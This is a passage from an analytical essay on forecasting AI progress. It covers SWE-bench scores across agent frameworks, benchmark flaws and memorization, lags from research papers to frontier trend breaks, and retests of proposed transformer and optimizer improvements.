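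Yang and colleagues tested what their design added by running GPT-4 Turbo in three setups on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 bug fixes that are more self-contained. The model solved 2.67 percent when it wrote a patch in one go, 11 percent when it worked in a loop with an ordinary command line, and 18 percent when the loop used SWE-agent's special commands. The loop therefore accounted for about 8 of the 15 points gained, and the special commands for about 7.

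The score depended on the details of the interface. It fell from 18 percent to 10.3 percent without the command for editing a range of lines, and from 18 percent to 15 percent without the automatic check that rejected edits with syntax errors. The model did worse when it was shown a whole file instead of 100 lines. It also did worse with a search tool that presented results one at a time than with no search tool, because it read every result. Some of these differences amount to only a few tasks, but the larger ones show that GPT-4 Turbo needed a lot of help from the interface.

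Other teams quickly improved on SWE-agent. By 5 August 2024 the top scores were 20 percent on the full benchmark and 43 percent on Lite, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Better frameworks raised GPT-4's score on Lite about tenfold with essentially the same model, from 2.7 percent with an early retrieval system to 28.3 percent with a framework called CodeR.

### A new version of the benchmark

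OpenAI suspected that many SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so it had 93 programmers review 1,699 of them. The programmers flagged vague descriptions, tests that would reject correct patches, and other faults in 68.3 percent. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators then released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that had passed the review. With the same framework, GPT-4o solved 16 percent of the original benchmark and 33.2 percent of Verified. A forecaster who joined the two series would have recorded a 17-point jump even though neither the model nor the framework had changed.

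| Date | Version | Model | Framework | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Full | Claude 2 | None, patch written in one go | 1.96% |
| Spring 2024 | Full | GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-agent | 12.47% |
| Spring 2024 | Lite | GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| August 2024 | Full | Best entry | Various | 20% |
| August 2024 | Lite | Best entry | Various | 43% |
| August 2024 | Verified | GPT-4o | Agentless | 33.2% |
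| October 2024 | Verified | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompt and two tools | 49% |
| End of 2025 | Verified | Best entry | Various | 80.9% |

The 49 percent score comes from Anthropic and the final score from Epoch AI. Epoch AI also lists a score of 71.7 percent for OpenAI's o3 around the end of 2024. OpenAI had announced o3 by then but did not release it until April 2025.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4 percent of them had serious flaws. These included tests that required a particular function name not given in the task and tests that checked for features nobody had asked for.

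OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or their human-written fixes from memory. The projects are public, so this material was evidently in the models' training data.

By OpenAI's count, about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark, are flawed. Brand and Denain (2025), writing for Epoch AI in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had estimated 5 to 10 percent. If OpenAI's figure is right, a model that solved every sound task and no flawed one would score about 84 percent. By spring 2026 the top score was 93.9 percent, according to a comment by SWE-bench co-creator Ofir Press in kmdupree's forum thread *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The leading model must have passed about 50 of the tasks that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. Either the audit was too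 strict or the model had memorized some answers, and the last part of the rise is poor evidence of better programming.

A patch can also pass the tests without being good enough to use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in the benchmark reviewed patches written by AI, and they would not have accepted many of those that passed. A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.

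OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, a harder set with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Scores on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation.

### One model in several frameworks

Comparing one model's scores in different frameworks is the most direct way to see what frameworks contribute. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, using 254 public submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 63.4 percent across nine frameworks. The gap between the best and worst scores was 15.6 points for the typical model with at least two frameworks, and 12 points for the typical framework with at least two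 models.

Liu and colleagues also fitted a simple sum:

score = average + framework effect + model effect

The framework effects covered a range of 37.6 points and the model effects 47.9, so the two were of similar size. The submissions were not controlled experiments, and a skilled team may both choose a good model and tune its framework carefully. Submissions that nominally used the same framework and model on different dates still differed by a median of 5.4 points. The name "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" may also cover both the June and October 2024 versions, in which case part of its 30-point range comes from the change in model.

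The best framework depended on the model. Agentless, the framework behind GPT-4o's 33.2 percent, takes the model through a fixed sequence of finding the fault, writing patches and checking them. Brand and Denain report that GPT-4o scored only 23 percent in SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its next action. In the leaderboard data, Agentless beat an agent from the software company EPAM when both used GPT-4o, but lost to it when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Apparently only the stronger model benefited from more freedom.

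*ReCreate* (2026) made a larger claim for frameworks after comparing five that all used GPT-4o on Lite. The best framework solved 147 of the 300 tasks, while together the five solved 184, and *ReCreate* attributes the extra 37 to differences between frameworks. But five attempts in a single framework would also solve more tasks than one attempt, as the work on repeated sampling showed. A fair test would compare the five frameworks' combined total with the combined total from five runs of the best one.

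### Simple frameworks with stronger models

Anthropic's result in October 2024 was an early sign that models needed less help from the framework. Its framework had a prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, and the model decided what to do and when to stop. With this framework, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49 percent, above the previous record of 45 percent. Anthropic observed that the model corrected itself more often than older models and tried different solutions instead of repeating a mistake.

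Successful runs had also become longer. SWE-agent's successful runs with GPT-4 took a median of 12 steps. Because failed runs tended to be longer, Yang and colleagues doubted that a larger budget would help much. Anthropic found that many successful runs now took hundreds of turns. The model was working in the same loop but could keep making progress for much longer.

In July 2025 the SWE-bench team released mini-SWE-agent, a framework of about 100 lines of Python that gives the model only a command line. It scored 65 percent on SWE-bench Verified, so three years of work on interfaces had turned out to be largely unnecessary for the strongest models. The team uses it to compare models on equal terms and describes the set-up on its website as "just a simple ReAct agent loop".

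*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, collects results that allow a comparison in both directions.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's own framework | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 points |

In the same minimal framework, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scored 21 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). The advantage of a more elaborate framework shrank from 11 points with Claude to 2 with Gemini. The models come from different companies and the settings were not identical, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. Some of the 21 points may also come from answers learned in training.

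Other evidence mostly supports this. In its *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, the software company Verdent reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's score hardly changed when the company removed the advanced tools from its own product. That result is somewhat credible because it doesn't make the product look better. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three recent open models in three frameworks on 642 tasks and found that the framework mainly affected token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and half as many in a framework with more tools.

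Frameworks can still change a particular score a lot. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, Brand and Denain found that changing the framework moved GPT-5's score on Verified by up to 11 percent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. One likely reason is that developers now train models with particular tools. Some models often failed to call unfamiliar tools correctly, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 33 percent in Brand and Denain's set-up but 57.6 percent in DeepSeek's tests with Agentless. An unsuitable framework can therefore make a model score well below its ability, even if an elaborate framework no longer adds much.

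*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) gives a clearer example of such training. Models fine-tuned for SWE-agent beat the original model on a different programming task when both ran inside SWE-agent, but the advantage disappeared outside the framework. Some of the apparent improvement in programming may therefore come from practice with one set of tools.

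### How far the papers signaled the rise

SWE-bench did not exist when *ReAct* appeared, so it had no earlier trend for agent frameworks to break. But *ReAct* was an early signal of the rise that followed the first SWE-bench scores, because it described the loop that SWE-agent used and that the simplest frameworks still use. If the rise began with SWE-agent, *ReAct* preceded it by a year and a half. The SWE-agent paper was not an early signal of the first gains, because it appeared at the same time as the higher score.

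The cause of the rise changed around the middle of 2024. Before then, better frameworks got much more out of existing models, and someone following framework papers could see most of the gains being made. Afterward, better models supplied most of the rise on Verified. The papers showed that work was heading toward long tasks with tools, but gave little evidence of when models would be able to handle them. A forecaster who expected more elaborate frameworks to keep driving progress would have been right that scores would rise but wrong about the cause.

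The fine-tuning experiment in *ReAct* was the best clue to the second stage because it showed that a model trained for the loop could beat a much larger one that was only prompted. The experiment was small and used Wikipedia questions, and AutoGPT's failure a few months later gave readers a reason to discount it. Developers have not disclosed enough about their training to show how closely they followed this approach.

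Better training for tool use might also help to explain why scores began rising faster before o1. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not a reasoning model, yet in October 2024 it led on SWE-bench Verified and the METR time horizon, which both test models as agents. This explanation would fit a break that began in mid-2024, but it cannot account for the faster gains on mathematics tests, where models usually work without such tools.

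## Measuring the lag from paper to frontier score

The lag from a paper to a break in a benchmark trend depends on how both are dated. For the reasoning models of 2024, defensible choices give lags from about seven years to less than zero, so anyone comparing lags should set the rules for choosing dates before looking at the results.

### When to start the clock

The lag can be measured from as early as the idea's first appearance, which for self-training was expert iteration in 2017, seven years before o1. If we measure instead from STaR in March 2022, the first of these papers to train a language model on its own written reasoning, the lag is 30 months.

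A stricter rule measures the lag from the first reported gain on the benchmark whose trend later broke. Neither ECI nor the METR horizon existed when these papers appeared, so the rule needs a substitute benchmark, here MATH. STaR did not report results on MATH, but its successor ReST-EM reported a gain on it in December 2023, nine months before o1.

The strictest rule starts the lag when evidence of scaling becomes public, meaning evidence that a score keeps rising as developers put more computation into the method. For repeated sampling, *Large Language Monkeys* reported such evidence in July 2024, two months before o1. For reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the evidence first appeared publicly in OpenAI's announcement of o1, so the lag is zero.

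Starting the lag at a later date gives a forecaster more information but less warning. By definition, a signal requires only a demonstration, so the lags below start on the date each paper first showed that its method worked.

The paper's date should be the date of its first public version, because citation years can mislead. Rotary position embedding, a way of encoding where each token stands in a text, often carries the year 2024 in reference lists. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, dates it to February 2021. Revisions can also make a result seem older than it is. The largest Tülu 3 model appeared only in a later version of the paper, so nobody could have used its result in November 2024, when the first version came out.

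### When to stop it

The simplest end date is the release of the first model credited with the break. Metz (2024) reported the release of o1 on 12 September 2024. Using that date assumes that o1 caused the break. A date estimated from the scores avoids this assumption but is much less precise. The ECI estimate placed the break in April 2024, with a 90 percent range from March 2023 to August 2024. Across that range, STaR preceded the break by 12 to 29 months, while *Let's Verify Step by Step* came anywhere from 15 months before it to two months after it.

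A company may also publish a score long before it releases the model. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o3 with a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. Google published a record MATH score for Minerva in June 2022 but never released the model, so the frontier score did not move that month if only released models count. The first released model to do as well was probably GPT-4, in March 2023. GPT-4 scored 52.9 percent in DeepSeek's comparison, though DeepSeek may have used figures for a newer version.

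The table gives the start and end dates of the lag for each break. The lag runs from April to September 2024 for the 2024 break, and from June 2022 to March 2023 for the jump on MATH. All lags are differences between calendar months, so each can be off by almost a month.

| Work | Published | Break | Lag to earlier end date (months) | Lag to later end date (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned verifiers (Cobbe and colleagues) | October 2021 | 2024 | 30 | 35 |
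| STaR | March 2022 | 2024 | 25 | 30 |
| *Let's Verify Step by Step* | May 2023 | 2024 | 11 | 16 |
| ReST-EM | December 2023 | 2024 | 4 | 9 |
| GRPO | February 2024 | 2024 | 2 | 7 |
| Quiet-STaR | March 2024 | 2024 | 1 | 6 |
| *Large Language Monkeys* | July 2024 | 2024 | −3 | 2 |
| Snell and colleagues | August 2024 | 2024 | −4 | 1 |
| Scratchpads | November 2021 | MATH | 7 | 16 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | January 2022 | MATH | 5 | 14 |
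| Majority voting | March 2022 | MATH | 3 | 12 |

Eight of the eleven rows describe the same break, so they are not eight separate measurements of the lag. The lags in the last column range from 1 to 35 months, mostly because they are counted from different papers. Someone who picks the paper after the break can report almost any lag. The rule of using the first demonstration leaves STaR for self-training and Cobbe and colleagues for verifiers, with lags of two to three years.

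Dating the break to April rather than September makes little difference to the lag for STaR. It matters a great deal for the paper by Snell and colleagues, which appeared one month before o1 but four months after the April date. If the break came in April, that paper could not have been an early signal of it.

OpenAI may have dropped the step graders, but *Let's Verify* still has a claim to its place in the table because some of the people behind o1 were already working on the same problem 16 months earlier. Hunter Lightman, the lead author of *Let's Verify*, was on OpenAI's MathGen team, which taught models to solve competition mathematics. According to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*, people now consider that team's work instrumental to the company's reasoning models.

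Agent frameworks are missing from the table because SWE-bench had no earlier trend for them to break.

### Seven months from scratchpads to Minerva

The best score on MATH rose from 6.9 percent in August 2021 to 50.3 percent ten months later. In that time, researchers published three of the methods behind the increase.

The first paper, in November 2021, introduced scratchpads by training language models to write out the intermediate steps of a calculation before giving the result. In January 2022, chain-of-thought prompting got a similar effect without further training. The user puts a few worked examples, with their reasoning, before the question, and a large enough model imitates them. Majority voting over chains of thought followed in March 2022.

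Minerva followed in June. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a Google model trained first on general text and then on technical material. Minerva used no calculator or other outside tool. Besides its results on MATH, it correctly answered nearly a third of more than 200 undergraduate problems in physics, biology, chemistry, economics and other sciences.

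In the lecture *RL for LLMs*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (2026) separates out the effect of voting. Minerva scored 33.6 percent on MATH without voting and 50.3 percent with it, so voting supplied about 17 of the 43 points gained since August 2021. The other 27 or so came from a mixture of a larger model, the extra technical training and step-by-step reasoning, but these scores don't show how much each contributed. A reader who followed all three papers would have known about voting and step-by-step reasoning by the end of March, but none of the papers covered the technical training.

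The lag was short partly because two of the methods work on an existing model, so a company can try a new prompt or a vote within days. A new training method takes longer to try because someone has to run the training, and reinforcement learning on the scale of o1 or R1 is a large undertaking. The lag was also short because all three methods came from Google, which built Minerva, so nobody outside the company had to notice them first.

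Such a short lag is of little use to someone who forecasts once a year. In a contest that ran from August to the end of September 2021, forecasters as a group predicted a score of 12.7 percent on MATH for the end of June 2022. They could not have used the three papers, because the earliest appeared two months after the contest closed.

For a paper to improve a forecast, it has to appear before the forecast, and the break has to fall between the forecast and the date it concerns. Suppose a forecaster revises once a year and breaks fall at random between revisions. If a paper leads its break by L months, where L is less than 12, it will be available at the last revision before the break with probability

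L / 12

A forecaster who revises once a year has a 25 percent chance of doing so during the three-month lag for majority voting, and a 58 percent chance during the seven-month lag for scratchpads. One who revises every month would have had time to use all three papers. How often forecasters update can therefore matter as much as how many papers they read.

### How long adopted methods waited

Two breaks are too few to establish a typical lag. A catalogue by Barnett, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, provides a larger sample of a related quantity, the time from publication to use. It lists 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, which were leading open models with unusually detailed technical reports. Barnett compiled it to find out how much computation such innovations take to develop, but an appendix also gives a date for each.

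Each wait runs from one of those dates to the date of the Llama 3 paper (23 July 2024), or of the DeepSeek-V3 report (27 December 2024) for methods that only DeepSeek used. The median wait is about 28 months, and the middle half of the waits range from 11 to 57 months. The longest is 131 months, for warp specialization, a technique from early 2014 for dividing work on a graphics chip. It predates the type of network that both models use. Two methods had a wait of zero because they were published in the models' own reports.

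Ten of the 36 methods took less than a year to reach these models, 15 took less than two years, and 22 took less than three. So even a forecaster who knew that a new method would be good enough for a frontier model would have been right only 42 percent of the time when predicting that it would reach one within two years.

Companies adopt their own methods faster than methods from elsewhere. Five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, with lags ranging from zero to about 12 months and a median of six. The median for all the others in the catalogue was about 31 months. Google's path to Minerva fits this pattern. The comparison may exaggerate the difference. Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own organization's work, and a company can choose to publish a method shortly before the model that uses it.

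Several features of the catalogue limit what it can say about lags:

- **Inherited methods.** Llama 3 builds on Llama 2, which builds on the first LLaMA, from February 2023. Any method already in that first model reached use 17 months earlier than the calculation assumes, so the true waits were often shorter.
- **Recent papers.** Fourteen of the 36 date from 2023 or 2024 and could not have waited more than two years. Their short waits are no evidence that companies now adopt methods faster.
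- **Adopted methods only.** A paper that no developer ever used has no waiting time and does not appear. For a reader who doesn't know which papers will succeed, the chance of use within two years is well below 42 percent.
- **Pretraining only.** The catalogue leaves out reinforcement learning for reasoning, the kind of method most closely linked to the 2024 break.

The use of a method is also much less significant than a break in the benchmark trend. Most of these methods made training somewhat cheaper or more stable and helped keep the existing trend going.

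### Why nobody built o1 in 2022

After OpenAI announced o1 and o3, a participant in an online forum asked why nobody had applied the same training to GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 sooner, at a decent scale. The method seemed to be rewarding a language model for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. Companies were already using reinforcement learning to make chatbots follow instructions, and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning had become famous in 2022. OpenAI might have been busy, the participant argued, but Google DeepMind had the money and staff to try many unusual experiments at once.

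One answer was that simple ideas take a lot of work. A team with a new training method may spend months getting results worse than the baseline, unable to tell whether the idea is bad or the code has a bug. Once the method works, engineers still have to make it stable at large scale. A company rushing to release a product will prefer a proven method. The questioner suspected instead that the obvious recipe fails without some undisclosed trick. *DeepSeek-R1* is evidence against that, since R1-Zero used almost exactly the obvious recipe.

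**Weak starting models** are a better explanation for the early part of the delay. In an interview for Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Noam Brown said that extra thinking helps only a model that already has a certain level of ability. He thought it would have achieved almost nothing with GPT-2, and STaR's failure on that model supports this. The interviewers suggested that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had to come before o1, but acknowledged that no experiment had tested this. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* puts the threshold at models from about 2024, and adds that the tools for reinforcement learning had matured by then.

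OpenAI must have reached the threshold somewhat earlier, because TechCrunch dates its breakthrough to 2023. A more direct test would be to apply R1's training to a pretrained model from 2022.

Noam Brown has also argued that the delay was avoidable. TechCrunch's *OpenAI research lead Noam Brown thinks certain AI ‘reasoning’ models could’ve arrived* (2025) reports that he told a conference some kinds of reasoning AI could have existed 20 years earlier if researchers had known the right approach, and that they had neglected this line of research. His claim covers only "certain forms" of reasoning, so it doesn't contradict the pigeon comparison. Brown had worked on poker programs, whose developers competed for years by building ever larger models and mostly didn't give them time to think during play. A poker program can benefit from thinking without a language model, so the threshold argument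 doesn't apply to it.

**Scarce staff and chips** help explain the later part of the lag. Researchers at OpenAI had to persuade the company's leaders to give them both, and a convincing result was the surest way to do it. After the 2023 breakthrough, OpenAI formed a team to develop the approach, later merged the team's work into o1, and diverted people and chips from other projects. Some former employees told TechCrunch that rival laboratories could not always invest so much in an idea.

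Barnett found that about half the innovations in the catalogue would have been possible with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Checking that a method still works at full scale may take far more, and only some of the papers include such a check. A published method can therefore go unused for years because nobody has funded the large experiment.

### Gains that appear only at scale

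Some methods barely improve a small model but greatly improve a large one. The usual measure of a method's effect is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. A method with a gain of 2 improves a model as much as doubling its training compute.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while reading and writing text. In 2019 its inventor tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it showed little benefit. As models grew, memory became a serious constraint, and developers adopted the method for Google's PaLM and several other large models.

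Josephson's team at the University of Chicago surveyed the literature and tested several methods on a small version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three methods that help models of any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5. Published estimates of the gain from methods that depend on scale run from 10 to 50 or more. The most important of these methods is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Josephson roughly estimates that scale-dependent methods account for perhaps 99 percent of the total gain.

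Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing well-known improvements from a small transformer one at a time. An earlier estimate had put the improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, but most of the improvements they tested were worth less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped, so the measured total gain was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from the transformer itself.

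They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extending the curves to the amounts of computation common in 2017 gave a factor of about 77. In their reconstruction of progress up to 2023, two scale-dependent changes supplied 88 percent of the gains on a logarithmic scale: the move to transformers, and a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing computation between model size and training data. The largest network in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 88 percent depends on a long extrapolation.

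Scale dependence can create a lag even if everyone has read the paper. Suppose, as an invented example, that a method's gain grows with the fourth root of training compute, and that compute grows fourfold a year. If the gain is 1 today, meaning no benefit, it will grow by a factor of √2 each year. The method will be worth a doubling of compute after two years and a tenfold increase after almost seven. More generally, if the gain grows as the power β of compute and compute grows by a factor g each year, reaching a gain of G takes

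ln G / (β ln g)

years. A forecaster who knew β could date the method's arrival, but estimating it requires results at several sizes, and many papers report only one or two.

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI progress, objects that developers may not need frontier-scale experiments to find such methods. He argues that they can extrapolate from smaller ones, and that progress in algorithms has not slowed even though only a few companies now train the largest models. Josephson agrees the point is fair but replies that "small" now means something different. An experiment on hundreds of top-end chips is small compared with training GPT-4 but enormous by the standards of a few years ago or of a university. Both positions imply that the companies can tell from mid-sized experiments which methods will matter, while outside forecasters reading papers on small models mostly cannot.

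Josephson and Gundlach both studied pretraining, so neither result applies directly to reasoning. But reasoning may follow a similar pattern, since rewards for correct answers had little effect in Tülu 3's light test and a large effect in R1-Zero's heavier one.

People who have seen the results can also misjudge them. Noam Brown told Latent Space about a colleague who left OpenAI for a rival after the company had discovered its reasoning method but before it announced o1. The colleague had thought OpenAI was making too much of the new models. After the announcement, people at the rival laboratory saw o1 as a major advance and redirected their research towards it. Brown had also wrongly expected the problem to take a long time, while OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever thought it might not be so hard. If people with inside knowledge could disagree this much, an outsider with only the STaR paper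 had little chance of predicting the date.

### What the papers leave out

A lag measured from papers treats publication as the start of the process, although a company may have had the method for much longer. In simple terms,

measured lag = time from discovery to break − time from discovery to publication

If a company takes ten months to turn a discovery into a product and publishes the discovery after six, the public gets four months' warning. If it publishes nothing before the release, the measured lag is zero or the break has no signal.

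OpenAI's reasoning work is the best-documented example. In November 2023 its board briefly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Reuters, citing two unnamed sources, reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) that several researchers had written to the board beforehand about a powerful discovery they said could threaten humanity. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, gave the project's name as Q*.

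TechCrunch later reported that Q* became Strawberry, which led directly to o1. The method combined a language model, reinforcement learning and extra test-time compute, none of them new on its own. If that account is right, up to 20 of the 30 months from STaR to o1 passed before OpenAI got the method working, and at least ten more passed before it released a model. Latent Space has also repeated an unconfirmed story that Sutskever was exploring test-time compute in 2021 under the name GPT-Zero. If it is true, OpenAI was working on the problem before STaR appeared, and the paper may not have influenced the company's research.

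The leak helped readers work out which published work to look at, but it was not a signal in the sense used here because it did not show a method working. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project* interpreted the rumours through OpenAI's public research on verifiers, including *Let's Verify*. That was a sensible guess, since Lightman's team turned out to be central. A reader who combined the leak with the papers could have identified the right company and problem ten months before o1, but could not have predicted how much scores would rise.

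Companies have since become more guarded. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and could wait six months before publishing generative AI work it considered strategic. A six-month delay would have removed most of the warning before Minerva. Scratchpads would have appeared one month before Minerva's score, chain-of-thought prompting one month after it, and majority voting three months after it.

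Evidence from 2026 about what laboratories withhold is thinner and mostly indirect. METR's October assessment of Anthropic, for example, contains redacted material. In a forum thread by Ruthenis, one commenter stressed that METR's conclusion rested on far more than the published graph, while another doubted that the hidden evidence would be convincing. The redactions concern the pace of research and do not show whether Anthropic has an unpublished method that will move the frontier. The frontier score can also omit whole systems. Epoch AI's list of models includes AI co-mathematician, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2026, but marks it as unreleased and gives it no index score.

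As companies become more secretive, lags from 2021 and 2022 probably overstate how much warning papers will give in future. Secrecy also makes a short lag hard to interpret, because a company may have adopted a new idea quickly or published an old one late. University papers such as STaR have less of this problem, but university researchers can seldom afford the large experiments that would show how much a method will matter.

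Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, limit how long a developer can stay ahead by keeping a method secret. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or about eight ECI points, according to Epoch AI. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. A developer that catches up may have used a different method, and downloadable parameters alone do not reveal how a model was trained. But DeepSeek described R1's training in detail four months after o1, a pace that RLHF Book calls surprisingly fast.

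Those four months come after the frontier score has moved, so an open replication is too late to warn of the original break. It may still help someone forecasting a single company's progress. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic's best ECI scores began to rise faster only late that year. If reasoning training caused both accelerations, a forecaster following Anthropic had most of a year to read about the method.

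## Counting the promising papers that led to no break

Nearly every paper in the lag table is there because a break followed it. To judge a promising new paper, a reader also needs to know how many promising papers led to no break.

### Precision, recall and base rates

Suppose a reader flags some papers as likely signals of a break. Precision is the share of flagged papers that precede a break, and recall is the share of papers preceding a break that the reader flagged. A list of only the papers that preceded breaks helps a little with recall, since we can ask whether a careful reader would have noticed each one. We can't calculate precision from it, because it leaves out the promising papers that led to no break.

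In an invented example, 100 papers published in one year each promise a new paradigm, and 3 of them precede a break. A reader flags 2 of those 3 and about a fifth of the other 97.

| | Precedes a break | Leads to no break | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2 | 19 | 21 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 78 | 79 |
| Total | 3 | 97 | 100 |

Recall is 2 out of 3, or 67 percent. Precision is 2 out of 21, or 9.5 percent. The reader has some skill, being 3.4 times as likely to flag a true signal as a dud. Precision is low because of the base rate, the 3 percent of papers that precede a break at all. Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

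P(break | flag) = P(flag | break) × P(break) / P(flag)

The likelihood ratio, 3.4, is easier to use with odds. The odds before reading are 3 to 97, and multiplying them by 3.4 gives about 2 to 19, which matches the table.

If the reader had also flagged the third paper, precision would have risen to 14 percent. Cutting the false flags from 19 to 5 instead would have raised it to 29 percent. When the base rate is this low, learning to reject bad papers helps more than learning to spot good ones. For a flagged paper to have even odds of leading to a break, the flag would need a likelihood ratio of about 32.

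Counts of promising AI papers that led to no break are hard to find, partly because there is no agreed definition of "promising". But other researchers have retested some published methods to check whether the reported gains hold up. A method that doesn't work cannot raise the frontier score, so if the retests are right, the share of methods that pass is a rough upper limit on precision, the share of promising papers that lead to a break.

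### Forty changes to the transformer

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase. Their baseline had 223 million parameters. They kept hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) fixed across versions and tried to match either parameter count or computation. They trained each version on the same web text, then fine-tuned it on three language tasks. They also trained each version separately to translate English into German.

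Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped were mainly small adjustments, such as a different activation function; changes that added parameters or slowed the model down; and changes that researchers had first developed in the same codebase. The last group suggests that some gains depend on details of the code that other codebases don't share.

The team checked whether they had built or tuned the methods badly. They wrote to the creators of 12 methods, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. They also spent 25 runs tuning one disappointing method, the Universal Transformer. Only two runs beat their first attempt, and neither matched the ordinary transformer.

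Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, put the number of meaningful improvements in the 2021 study at about five. They then tested 19 mostly newer changes on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, judging them by average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. They trained the baseline three times with different random seeds to see how much its score moved by luck. Six changes looked better than the baseline. But if none of 19 changes has any effect, and each gets a separate test at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false success is

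1 − 0.95^19 = 62 percent

After a correction for this, two changes were left. One then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other, Softpick, had added 0.9 points at the smaller size.

A retest can also reject a method that works. Hyper-connections, which give information several parallel routes between a network's layers, scored 2 points below the baseline in this study and broke down at the larger size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) nevertheless describes a large model that uses a modified form of them. Zhao and colleagues tested a simplified version because their shared code could not support the full one, and they warn that some of the methods that failed in their tests may help at larger scales.

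### An optimizer that came back

An optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the model's parameters. AdamW has long been the standard, and many papers have proposed replacements with claimed training speedups of 1.4 to 2 times. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these with AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer separately and varying the amount of training data.

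Much of the claimed advantage came from weak baselines. Changing only the learning rate in one widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. No rival optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best was only about 1.1 times as fast.

These estimates are fragile because a model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows. If loss L varies with compute C as C^(−α), then a small percentage change in loss corresponds to a percentage change in compute 1/α times as large. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that α may be as low as 0.05. At that value, a 2 percent error in loss produces a 40 percent error in the estimated speedup, which is as large as the effect being measured.

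Muon was one of the better rivals to AdamW. AdamW adjusts every parameter separately, while Muon treats each matrix of parameters as a whole. If the gradient matrix factors as G = UΣVᵀ, Muon's basic step is −ηUVᵀ, where η is the learning rate. Dropping Σ makes the step the same size in every direction in the matrix. Wen, Hall and colleagues extended their fitted curves to 7 billion parameters and predicted that Muon would end up slightly worse than AdamW, so a reader in September 2025 could reasonably have counted Muon as a false alarm.

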